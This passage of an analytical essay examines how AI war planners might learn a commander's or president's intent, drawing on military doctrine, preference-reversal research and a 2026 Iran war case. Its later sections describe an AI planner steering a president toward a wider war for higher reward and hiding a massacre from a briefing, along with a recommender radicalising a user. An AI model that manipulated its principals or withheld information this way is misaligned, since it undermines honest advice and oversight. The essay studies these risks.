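At 3:30 the captain finds that the river has almost dried up. Trucks can drive across the bed, but ambulances still need the bridge. The radio is jammed. Blowing up the bridge would complete the task, but it wouldn't stop any reinforcements and would cut off the hospital. The captain leaves it standing and blocks the road farther on, where it narrows between two walls.

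American officers should also understand the intent of the commanders one and two levels above them, which for this captain means the battalion and brigade commanders. The brigade commander wants transport planes to land by noon. If some trucks get past the roadblock and onto the runway, the captain could stop them with mortars, but the craters would keep the planes from landing. A captain who knew only the battalion's purpose would probably fire, but this one also knows the brigade's and sends soldiers after the trucks on foot.

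Written orders may not state the purpose behind them. Stewart reports that when the psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 American intent statements from field exercises, only eight gave any higher-level goals, and more than a third of the content repeated the plan. The exercises did not simulate the higher headquarters, which may partly explain why so few statements included these goals. Park and colleagues propose an automated system that would find the intent of the two commanders above a unit by analyzing the text of its orders, but it could not identify a purpose that the orders leave out.

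Klein also sorted the contents of intent statements into seven kinds. Anti-goals, the results a commander wanted to avoid, appeared least often, and Australian officers in a later survey rated them least important. An AI planner would probably need anti-goals more than a captain does, since a captain knows without being told that the brigade doesn't want its hospital shelled.

A subordinate can misunderstand even a well-written statement of intent. In a backbrief, the subordinate explains the task to the commander in their own words before carrying it out. A captain who says "I'm there to bring down the bridge" has missed the purpose, while one who says "I'm there to keep trucks off the airfield, and I'll start with the bridge" has understood it. Australian doctrine warns that without backbriefs "two battles will be fought", the one the commander imagines and the one the subordinate is fighting.

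General Ulysses Grant got something close to a backbrief by letter in April 1864. He told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan. Sherman's reply six days later promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant had not mentioned that danger in the passages the American manual quotes, so the reply showed that Sherman understood how his campaign served the larger one.

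### What people bring to a short statement

Stewart, borrowing from the researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, compares intent to an iceberg. The explicit part is what the commander writes or says. The much larger implicit part consists of the personal, military and cultural expectations that a subordinate uses to interpret the explicit part.

Officers acquire the implicit part through shared training. Benjamin Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, stress map exercises, decision games and rehearsals, which give officers common reference points. Trust makes officers willing to act on what they have learned. Australian doctrine holds that subordinates show initiative only if they expect their commander to stand by an honest mistake. If the captain's roadblock had failed and the commander had punished the choice, officers would probably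 have blown up every later bridge on time, as ordered.

The commander also remains responsible for the result. American doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility. After a 2017 raid in Yemen killed an American serviceman and several civilians, the head of Central Command publicly accepted responsibility. Australian commanders can face criminal charges over a subordinate's war crimes if they knew of the crimes or recklessly ignored the risk of them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report them.

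Officers often misjudge what their superiors want. Lawrence Shattuck of West Point had American battalion commanders write orders and their company commanders write plans to carry them out. He then described surprising developments to both groups and compared their answers. The battalion commanders judged that their subordinates' responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, and Shattuck later discounted six of those. Company commanders who had served longer under the same superior showed no clear advantage.

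Stewart thinks the test may have been too strict because it asked whether subordinates chose the action their superior had in mind, when another action might also have served the purpose. He suspects that American officers treat intent as pointing to one solution, while British officers treat it as setting limits within which they may choose. In a small survey he cites, more than 80 percent of British officers ranked the higher commander's intent above the task or its stated purpose, compared with 40 percent of Americans, but he warns that the evidence is thin. An AI planner would still need to know which kind of statement it had received. It would reject good plans if it mistook limits for a single solution, and act with freedom nobody had granted if it made the opposite mistake.

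### Four attempts to brief a machine

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), a Dutch team, tried the idea with working officers. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, they present a tool that extracts the relevant information from an intent statement written in ordinary language. The tool shows the commander the extracted information in visual form, as a backbrief, then scores how well a course of action would serve the intent. A simulator could use that score to compare many plans. Previously, somebody had to program the intent by hand.

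Schadd and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of the tool's understanding and tried the results on platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood and liked being able to check its understanding. Because the test was qualitative, it shows that officers found the backbrief useful but not that using the score leads to better plans being chosen. Platoon commanders lead a few dozen soldiers, and intent is rarely more concrete than at that level.

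The score also reintroduces a fixed goal. Once the tool has turned a paragraph into a number, a simulator can maximize that number and ignore whatever the paragraph left out. The visual backbrief gives the commander one chance to catch an error before that happens. A planner that maintained uncertainty about its objective would keep treating the paragraph as evidence of the commander's intent, even after the commander had approved the picture.

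Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a form of intent to use when jamming cuts them off from their operators. Each drone would carry a list of key tasks, such as searching certain places for certain vehicles, and would fly back toward its operator to report what it found. Corbett illustrates this with a fictional mission and notes that little research on machine-readable intent deals with military uses. He concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of intent to translate into code. But key tasks resemble ordinary orders and can go out of date in the same way. A drone given only the captain's task and key tasks would have instructions to block the harbor road, but nothing to indicate that it could stop at dawn.

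Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises a machine and can step in, with "meaningful human command". The person would state the intent and limits, and the machine would choose the method. Their main argument is that constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam.

They illustrate the model with a story in which a robotic vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment. The commander tells it to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey, and the vehicle repeats the mission back. Later it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle reports it, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle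 goes ahead. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues use this story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines.

| Could it apply to machines? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Fully | Fully |
| Following the commander's intent | Partly | Fully |
| Following mission orders | Partly | Fully |
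| Showing disciplined initiative | Partly | Within set bounds |
| Sharing an understanding of the task | Partly | As working confidence |
| Trusting each other | Not at all | Not at all |

Four ratings rise in the story, but nobody has built or tested the vehicle, so the story only illustrates what the model would look like if it worked. It is also a favorable case, because the detour takes only a few minutes and the commander agrees with it afterward. Taking more freedom when the radio fails would be alarming in a planner that had just asked whether it could sink the neighbor's fleet.

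Annett and Giordano (2026) propose SYNTHComm in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense. They argue that human approval of the final strike comes too late, because the software has already narrowed the choice by positioning forces and ranking targets. They would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that shape every step.

SYNTHComm treats a machine's behavior as a mixture of frequencies, like sound. Slow-changing elements, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, are low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events are high ones. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), raises or lowers each frequency in the machine's own activity, *A*(*f*), to produce the permitted behavior, *S*(*f*). On the island, the low frequencies might include staying out of the neighbor's capital, and the high ones might include steering a drone around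 a gun. When conditions changed quickly, the software would give local reactions more weight while keeping the basic limits.

Annett and Giordano report no test and don't explain how to turn a sentence such as "keep the ally on our side" into a weight. They also assume that intent changes slowly. Kennedy's intent changed several times in a week, and software designed to keep intent steady could treat a president's new remark as noise.

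### Can a machine follow loose instructions?

The case against automating mission command starts from how much a commander's short statement of intent leaves unsaid. According to this argument, a machine will probably misread such statements because it has not shared an officer's training and cannot trust its commander. It also cannot be court-martialed, so nobody below the commander can answer for the mistake. The concern about misreading was plainly right for older software, because engineers had to foresee each goal and write it into the program.

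Language models have weakened that part. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who says a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent built on a language model could compare the camera feeds, notice a scrap of blue that matches the hostage's clothes and give a reasoned guess, though nobody had programmed it to look for hostages. Such an agent can also break a broad instruction into smaller goals and reorder them when a new threat appears. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for systems that let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language by stating effects, limits, timing and priorities.

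Colonel Ryan Bell, whose Army air assault brigade has been bringing AI into all its staff sections, said that language models were poor at developing courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Newer models may already do better. His complaint also concerns how to carry out a mission rather than why, since a model could understand why the captain must stop the trucks but still put the roadblock on the wrong side of a hill.

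Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could state an intent to a group of drones if the soldier and the software shared enough points of reference. They want the Army to collect these from exercises and wargames and keep the collection up to date. That would give the software some of the unstated understanding that officers rely on, but not all of it, because officers also learn from things no exercise records, such as how their colonel reacted the last time somebody ignored an order.

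Davidovic accepts that the models interpret well and objects to using them for that reason. When an agent breaks an intent into smaller goals, it decides what the commander meant. Its memory of earlier events also changes how it reads new instructions, so it may act differently in two situations that look identical to the officer in charge. Neither the commander's intent nor the developer's could then explain a bad strike. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justify using such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles when lives are at stake.

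But mission command has always left interpretation to subordinates. The captain at the bridge decided what the battalion commander meant, and a different captain might have blown it up. The difference is that a captain can be questioned by an investigator and punished by a court. So Davidovic's objection is mostly about responsibility, and it is hardest to answer where agents make thousands of choices too quickly for anyone to check. An AI planner preparing a campaign has hours or days, so it can explain its reading of the aim to a person who then signs the plan and answers for it.

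That defense depends on the planner volunteering its interpretation, but the agents that Li and colleagues tested seldom asked about details their users had left out. A headquarters could require a backbrief every time, whether or not the planner was uncertain.

### From a bridge to a war aim

A tactical commander's intent can include some political aims. *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, in Chief Executive, reproduces one American officer's statement of intent for a city in Iraq, which lists controlling the main roads and securing the hospital as key tasks. In its end state, Iraqi police and soldiers visibly guard the streets, everyone has medical care, and the population feels safe again. A platoon leader who had read the statement and had to choose between an American checkpoint and an Iraqi one with Americans standing behind it would know to pick the second.

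The statement works because the officer had already turned a political hope into things a soldier can see on a street. Often nobody has done this for a president's aim. Suppose that at sunrise the garrison's commander offers to withdraw his soldiers at once if they can keep their weapons and the neighbor's boats can go on fishing in the island's waters. Accepting would clear the airfield and spare the hospital, so it serves every purpose in both the captain's order and the brigade's. But the president may see the fishing grounds as the reason for the war. General Schwarzkopf had achieved the aims he was given when he made a similar mistake in 1991, with his concession on Iraqi helicopters.

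Doctrine gives reasons for caution about stretching mission command this far. The American definition covers only the *military* end state. Australian doctrine recommends prescriptive command when rival powers are competing and a miscalculation "could be calamitous", which describes most decisions a president would care about. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that strategic risk and political consequences are reasons to make decisions at a higher level, while the need for speed and poor communications are reasons to delegate them. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time. They also expect automated units to move control upward, because a junior officer could not usefully intervene in machines that coordinate faster than people think.

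Political aims also pass through more people. Suppose the president's aim reaches the brigade in three steps, and each step preserves it 53 percent of the time, Shattuck's higher figure. About 15 percent (0.53³) of decisions at the bottom would match what the president wanted. If commanders used backbriefs to catch and correct half the errors at each step, the share would rise to about 45 percent. These figures are rough because real errors would not be independent. An AI planner could shorten the chain by giving every headquarters the president's own words. But a president speaks differently to a cabinet than to a brigade, and may not want a captain to read that the island is worth at most 200 lives.

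Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, left his operation orders to his staff but always wrote the intention paragraph himself. A president could do the same, and for a war the paragraph would need anti-goals as well as goals, such as not bargaining over the fishing grounds, not losing the ally and not striking the capital. The president should also state what is still undecided. A captain who reads "the president has not decided about the fleet" knows to leave the fleet alone, but would have to guess if the paragraph didn't mention it.

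The backbrief probably transfers better than the rest of mission command, because it doesn't require the president and the planner to have trained together. The planner could describe half a dozen developments, including an offer of surrender with conditions, and write down what it would recommend in each. The president would answer separately, as Shattuck's battalion commanders did, and they could then compare answers. Different answers would not always mean a misunderstanding, so the president would also have to say whether the planner's choice was acceptable. This could all be done in an hour before the landing. The captain would still have no guidance on any offer that neither the planner nor the president had imagined.

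## Whether leaders have stable aims to learn

Comparing answers for an hour before the landing helps the AI planner only if the president would give the same answers next week. The assistance game takes this for granted, because the president in it knows one aim from the start and keeps it. Suppose instead that the president says on Monday that the war is about the islanders' safety, and on Thursday that it is about the neighbor's fleet. There are at least four possible explanations:

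- The aim is private. The president wanted the fleet gone all along and gave the public a gentler reason.
- The aim is unformed. The president hasn't decided, and each interviewer's question suggested an answer.
- The aim is vague on purpose. One party in the cabinet will fight only for the islanders and another only to cripple the fleet, and the president needs both.
- The aim has changed. On Wednesday the fleet sank a ferry.

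The standard assistance game fits only the case in which leaders have an aim but keep it private. The planner can then learn about the aim from what they approve and refuse, ask them questions in confidence, and keep its conclusions out of widely read documents.

### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks for one. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. One pair offered a safe bet and a long shot:

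- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a stable preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

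The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they price a bet, and on the chance of winning when they choose between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the earlier experiments were careless and ran stricter ones with real money in 1979, but the reversals persisted.

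*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, reports a later experiment that is closer to a war planner's problem because people had to weigh lives against money. Under one road safety program, 500 people would die each year, and the program would cost $55 million. Under the other, 570 would die, and it would cost $12 million. When people chose between the programs, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

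An AI planner could learn how a president weighs lives against weeks of fighting by asking the president to choose between pairs of plans or to give a number. The two methods might lead it to infer different aims for the same president. The model of human choice used in assistance games treats people's departures from their aims as random errors, which average out over many questions. Errors caused by the form of the question do not average out, so asking more questions of the same kind would make the planner more confident in an aim that the format had helped to create.

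Plott later argued that people have underlying preferences and discover them through practice. Preference reversals decrease in some experiments where people trade the same bets repeatedly and see the results. His argument is reasonable for traders, but few presidents lead enough wars to learn their preferences this way. Presidents may still hold firm views on some matters before a war starts, as Kennedy did on avoiding a nuclear exchange.

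If the president hasn't formed an aim, asking for it repeatedly won't help. The planner should present the president with complete options and their likely downsides, much as Davidson and Golby want human staffs to do. It should also ask about each important trade-off in two different ways. If the answers conflict, the planner should show the president the conflict instead of averaging the answers, and avoid irreversible steps until the president has resolved it.

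### The case against fixed preferences

Even a president who answered every question consistently might not have the kind of aim that an assistance game is designed to learn. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They object to the common assumption in AI research that a person ranks all outcomes on one scale and tries, with some mistakes, to get the highest-ranked one. They argue that people start from values and reasons and use them to form preferences for the case at hand.

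Suppose the president prefers a landing because the garrison is mistreating the islanders. A planner that stored only the preference would keep recommending a landing even after the garrison's behavior improved. Storing the reason as well would let the improvement prompt it to ask whether the president still wanted a landing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a rational person need not be able to rank every pair of options. They point out that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable. A planner that efficiently carried out a president's wish for a massacre would therefore satisfy the theory.

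They would instead design an AI system for a social role, under standards that everyone with a stake in it negotiates and accepts. For a war planner, the standards might resemble a good staff officer's duties, such as giving honest estimates, offering real alternatives and refusing unlawful orders. The planner could meet them even when the president had no settled aim. But the standards would not determine whether to blockade the island or land on it. The neighbor's citizens are also among the people with the most at stake, and it is hard to see how they would take part in the negotiation.

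Supporters of assistance games can correctly answer that the mathematics allows the unknown aim to be anything, including a set of reasons. In practice, though, somebody has to describe the possible aims in a form the machine can use. For example, the Minecraft assistant handled a vast number of goals, all of which were blueprints.

### Vagueness with a purpose

A government can also fight for an aim that its members have never agreed on. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials who disagree about values can often agree on a policy, and that their agreement is the practical test of a good one. In the island cabinet, both parties could vote for a landing, but a planner that made them rank the islanders against the fleet might break up the majority.

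Leaders may also be deliberately vague about a plan they already have. On July 22, 1862, Abraham Lincoln told his cabinet that he intended to free the slaves in the rebelling states. A month later he wrote to the newspaper editor Horace Greeley that his "paramount object" was to save the Union, and that he would free all, some or none of the slaves to do it. He needed to keep the slave states on the border on his side. The letter was consistent with his plan, but few newspaper readers would have guessed from it that he had one.

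Leaders also stay vague to help them bargain, since a neighbor who knows the president's minimum terms has little reason to offer more. In these cases the planner should leave the public wording alone and prepare plans that suit every plausible reading. It should press only for choices that can't wait. Kennedy's advisers did something like this when they put off deciding whether to blockade fuel, a decision that would have shown whether the aim was to bring down Castro.

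A government may also stay vague so that it can call any result a success. The planner should not help with that, but it can't easily tell this motive from other reasons for being vague. A dated record of war aims would help here too, as long as it stayed confidential while a coalition or negotiation depended on secrecy.

### Old answers lose value

If aims can change, the planner should trust an answer less as it ages. Take again the two possible aims of restoring the border and removing the neighbor's government. Suppose that each week there is a chance *s* that the president switches from one to the other. A planner that starts with probability *p*₀ for removing the government, and then hears nothing more, should hold this probability after *n* weeks:

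*pₙ* = 0.5 + (*p*₀ − 0.5) × (1 − 2*s*)ⁿ

With *p*₀ at 95 percent and *s* at 5 percent, the probability is about 72 percent after seven weeks and 69 percent after eight. Under the earlier payoffs, the broad campaign on the mainland is better than the limited strike only if this probability is above about 70 percent. After eight weeks, the planner should therefore no longer favor the campaign without a new answer.

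This also eases the problem of a planner that stops deferring once it has learned the aim, because a planner that expects aims to change always has something left to learn. The 5 percent figure is invented, though, and real aims probably change in jumps. So the planner should also ask again after any event that could plausibly change the president's aims, such as heavy losses, an ally's withdrawal or an offer of terms.

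### What the United States said it wanted from Iran

President Donald Trump announced the war with Iran on February 28, 2026, in an eight-minute video, according to Ynet's *Nearing the end?*. By March 2, his timelines and goals varied depending on when he spoke and to whom, according to Axios' *Trump delivers Iran messaging through exclusive interview spree* (2026). After a week, NOTUS's *Trump Keeps Moving the Goalposts on His War With Iran* concluded that the administration had contradicted itself and repeatedly shifted its reasoning. Price (2026), in *'We negotiate with bombs,' Hegseth says of U.S. air campaign in Iran*, counted five presidential goals by late March, up from four. The later statements come mainly from Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) and Price's *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026).

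| Date in 2026 | Stated aim, or condition for ending the war | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | Eliminate "imminent threats" to Americans; destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry | NOTUS, Ynet |
| March 2 | Destroy missiles and the capacity to make them; destroy the navy; prevent a nuclear weapon; stop Iran arming groups abroad | Axios |
| March 6 | Unconditional surrender, followed by an "acceptable" leader | NOTUS |
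| March 20 | Degrade missiles; destroy the arms industry; eliminate the navy and air force; prevent nuclear capability; protect allies in the region | Price |
| April 7 | Military objectives already met; Iran must reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Axios |
| June 17 | A memorandum that ends the fighting, reopens the strait and starts 60 days of nuclear talks | Axios |
| August 19 | Isolate Iran economically, after the memorandum collapsed in July | Axios |
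| August 27 | Reopening the strait is now a prime goal | Price |

The White House maintains that its objectives have not changed. In March, its *Operation Epic Fury* called them "unchanged, unambiguous, and consistent". On April 1, the day Trump said in a televised address that the war was "nearing completion", the White House published *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime*. It collects 32 quotations from Trump and his officials, dated March 2 to March 31.

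The quotations support the claim in part. Most mention Iran's missiles, and most mention its navy, but only four mention ending Iran's support for armed groups abroad, the last on March 10. Destroying the air force first appears as an objective on March 30, in a list that Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless described as the objective "from the beginning". Trump had spoken of destroying Iran's ability to launch missiles, while Rubio spoke of a "severe diminishing" of that ability. The collection leaves out Trump's five-goal list of March 20.

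The White House and the press were partly talking about different things. The White House mostly defended its military objectives, and the main ones stayed fairly steady through March. The press also asked why the country was fighting and what would end the war, and the answers to those questions changed. On March 9, Trump told CBS News that the war was "very complete, pretty much", while the Defense Department posted that this was "just the beginning", according to Axios' *Trump's Iran war messaging is all over the map* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in late August analysts were still complaining that the United States was unclear about its goals.

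The war continues in early December. Iran rejected an American counterproposal on November 3, and American forces have kept up strikes around the strait and have been protecting merchant ships leaving it. According to American officials, Iran hit at least 15 of these ships in the second half of November. In his March 20 post, Trump had said that the countries that use the strait would have to guard it, and that the United States does not use it.

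### Could a planner tell the explanations apart?

Trump may have wanted oil to keep flowing all along, even though reopening the strait became a listed aim only after circumstances changed. The strait was open when the war began, so nobody had a reason to list reopening it. The engineer in the lava example left lava out of her scoring rule for the same reason.

Reports about Iran's aims have the same ambiguity. According to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026), control of the strait "has become" a key Iranian objective. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over*, the collapse of the memorandum "revealed" that control of the strait was Iran's core priority. The first wording implies that Iran's aim changed and the second that it had been hidden, and Iran's actions are consistent with both.

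Trump's position on Iran's government is even harder to classify. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on March 2 that the war was not a "so-called regime-change war, but the regime sure did change". Three days later, Trump wanted a say in choosing the next leader. On March 24, after strikes had killed much of the leadership, he asked, "this is regime change, right?" A planner could read these statements as signs of a private aim or of indecision, or as wording that would let Trump claim success either way.

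Axios finds one constant aim, that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. That aim did not settle what to do about roughly 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, probably buried under bombed sites. On March 23 Trump said the United States would retrieve it as part of a deal. In early April he said he didn't care about it because it was so far underground. In late May the plan was again to retrieve and destroy it, and the June memorandum called for Iran to dilute it. A planner that had learned the constant aim perfectly still could not have inferred from it whether to prepare a mission to seize the uranium.

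With private access, a planner could do better than a newspaper reader, because the four explanations predict different patterns.

| The aim is | Same trade-off put two ways on one day | Private and public statements | Answers before and after a major event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Answers agree | Differ | Agree |
| Unformed | Answers often conflict | Differ in no clear pattern | May differ even without an event |
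| Vague on purpose | President avoids the trade-off, at least in company | Same formula, or a clear aim only in private | Same formula, with a new meaning |
| Changing | Answers agree | Agree | Differ |

Suppose a president with a settled aim gives matching answers to the two versions 90 percent of the time, a president without one does so half the time, and the planner starts with even odds. One mismatch raises the probability that the aim is unformed to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent, but one match raises the probability of a settled aim only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64 percent. Reaching about 95 percent would take five matches in a row, and few presidents would agree to that many rounds of questions.

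Consistent answers can also mislead. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their Social Security numbers, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, but nearly all students still offered more for the better of two similar goods. Later experiments found a much weaker effect. If the finding holds even partly, a president might adopt an arbitrary figure for acceptable losses in the first briefing and defend it consistently for the rest of the war.

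The planner would often have to act without knowing why the president's aim was unclear. This is hardest when the aim could be either unformed or deliberately vague, because spelling out a trade-off helps an undecided president but can do damage if the vagueness is intentional. The planner could begin by asking the president in private, "Do you want to settle this now?" If the president said no, the planner still wouldn't know the aim, but would know to keep several plans ready.

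### Learning the limits first

Leaders may be more consistent about what they refuse than about what they want. Kennedy rejected Stevenson's suggestion to give up Guantánamo and never offered it, but he went from considering Castro's overthrow to promising not to invade Cuba. If this is typical, a planner could learn a leader's limits first and let the aim develop within them.

The Iran war gives this idea mixed support. In March and May, Trump made recovering the uranium conditional on Iran's agreement. Experts said that seizing it without permission would require a sizable American force inside Iran, so he may have had a limit on ground troops that appears in none of the lists. But limits that officials did announce failed to hold. The war outlasted Trump's forecast of four to five weeks. He made protecting allies in the region a goal in March, but in mid-August he threatened to bomb Oman,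 a friendly state, if it "gets in the way".

People also overstate how firm their limits are. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), studied values that people said they would never trade for anything. Many people became willing to trade them after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. A president who says they would never bomb the mainland might do so to stop missiles aimed at the capital. Limits stated in public can also be bargaining positions, so the planner should ask about them in private too.

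A better argument for starting with limits holds even if they are no steadier than aims. If the planner wrongly assumes that the president forbids strikes on the mainland, it will recommend something smaller, and the president can ask for more. If it misses a real ban, its plan may start a war that nobody can undo. AI agents also seem to need help with limits, since those in Huang and colleagues' tests usually completed their tasks but broke unstated rules.

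Refusals need interpretation, though. A president who rejects a landing with 500 expected deaths may object to the deaths, the timing or the effect on the ally. The planner could find out by changing one feature at a time, such as by asking about the same landing with 100 expected deaths. The planner also can't choose a plan from limits alone. Keeping the forces in position might violate no limit but leave the neighbor in possession of the island.

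Limits would also need renewing, but less often. If a limit has a 1 percent chance of switching each week instead of 5 percent, a planner's confidence in it would fall only from 95 to 88 percent over eight weeks. Nobody has measured either rate for wartime leaders. Historians could estimate both by dating the aims and refusals in several wars, though many refusals would be missing from the public record.

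## How an AI adviser can shape the aims it is trying to learn

To find out why a president refused a landing with 500 expected deaths, an AI planner might ask whether the president would approve the same landing with 100. The president may never have imagined a landing with so few losses and may start to want one, so a question meant to reveal the president's aim can change it.

Any adviser shapes a president's aims to some extent, because every briefing includes some options, leaves out others and puts one first. An AI planner would also write the forecasts, and it would use the president's answers to decide what to show next.

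### How a menu becomes an aim

Suppose the cabinet has an hour to discuss the island.

1. The planner has compared hundreds of plans but shows three: landings with one, two or three brigades. It leaves out a blockade, which scored slightly worse.
2. It adds forecasts of deaths, duration and success that nobody in the room can check.
3. The president picks two brigades.
4. The planner treats the choice as evidence that the president values the island highly.
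5. The next menu reflects that estimate. It offers strikes on mainland ports to protect the landing, and the blockade now scores much worse.
6. The president announces the landing, and soldiers die in it. By now the president sincerely wants the whole island and would reject a blockade.

Engineers can largely fix step 4. The planner has to judge the president's choice against the other options on the menu:

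P(choice | aim, menu) = exp(*β* × value of the choice) / sum of exp(*β* × value) over the options shown

A president who is offered only landings of different sizes has to pick one, even if they would have preferred a blockade. The choice therefore reveals something about the size of force the president wants, but little about whether they want to land at all.

The formula doesn't help with step 6, because the aim itself has changed and the planner's estimate of it is now accurate. Submitting the plan for approval gives little protection either, since the president would approve it. Presidents who form their preferences only when somebody asks would be the easiest to influence.

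### Rewards that a machine can influence

Nothing in those steps requires the planner to gain from changing the president's mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a machine sometimes would gain. Most models of machine learning use one fixed reward function. Theirs uses a family of them, *R*_θ, one for each state of mind *θ* that a person could be in. The machine's action *a* can change both the world and the person:

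*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

This is the probability that the world moves from *s* to *s*′ while the person moves from *θ* to *θ*′. In the standard assistance game, *θ* never changes.

In one example, a recommendation system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would rate the two actions differently after becoming a believer than before.

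| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 10 | −100 |
| As a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system tries to maximize the total of Bob's ratings, each given in his state of mind at the time. Over *H* rounds, leaving him alone gives a total of 10*H*, while showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 + 100(*H* − 1). Leaving him alone is better over two rounds, with a total of 20 against 0. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories is better, with 100 against 30, and the gap grows with each additional round. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, which can gain by moving people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy.

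The same arithmetic applies to the island. Suppose the earlier payoffs now accrue every week. A president who wants only the border back gets 60 a week from limited strikes, and one who wants the neighbor's government gone gets 80 a week from the broad campaign. The planner could spend the first week on briefings that move the president from the first aim to the second, which would yield only 10 that week. Over *n* weeks it would earn 10 + 80(*n* − 1) instead of 60*n*, which is more if the war lasts at least four weeks. The planner would widen the war without being told to, because a president with the larger aim would give it higher marks.

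Scoring everything by the president's original aim gives the planner a reason to keep that aim from changing, even though it seems to remove the earlier incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player likes delivering finished soups and would come to like handling onions after trying it. A robot that serves only the player's first preference has a reason to block the way to the onions. Similarly, if news of a massacre on the island would lead the president to want the neighbor's government gone, a planner that served the original aim would have a reason to leave the massacre out of the briefing.

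Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's states of mind should count. Each one either rewards unwelcome influence in some example or is so cautious that the machine can hardly act. One of the cautious rules allows a plan only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as inaction. If holding is worth zero, the limited strike passes, because it is worth 60 or 10 depending on the aim, and the broad campaign fails. But if the president might also come to care most about the ally, and the strike is worth −20 under that aim, the planner could only hold.

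Inaction is also a doubtful standard in a war. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts it as a way to limit manipulation but finds it inadequate when people's preferences were already becoming harmful. A cabinet that was coming to favor a disastrous troop landing would need an adviser to change the cabinet's mind.

The same mathematics can describe both good and bad influence. Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's table in an example about Diana, a tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudges beforehand but welcomes them afterward. Many people would approve of the nudges but object to what happened to Bob, although the two cases are formally identical. In war planning, an honest estimate of 5,000 deaths and an inflated one could both lead a president to give up the island. Clausewitz wanted leaders to adjust their aims in response to such estimates,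 so the planner's builders have to consider whether its estimates are honest rather than simply forbid it to change the president's mind.

Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to prove that such failures are possible, so the examples don't show how often a real planner would behave this way.

### The options Obama did not get

Human advisers can shape a decision by choosing which options to present, as they did in the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. President Barack Obama complained during the review that the military had essentially given him one option. Warden (2013), in *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, lists the first choices as 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 more troops. In a press report reproduced by the Progressive Policy Institute, a senior official said there was no option of 25,000 because "it would have been too tempting."

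The fullest account comes from the journalist Bob Woodward, in *Obama’s Wars*. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller option, and General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked one out. It would send 10,000 troops to hunt the Taliban and 10,000 to train Afghan forces. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, refused to let it leave the Pentagon. Cartwright replied that his oath required him to give advice when asked. Obama heard about the option anyway and ordered Mullen and Defense Secretary Robert Gates to present it.

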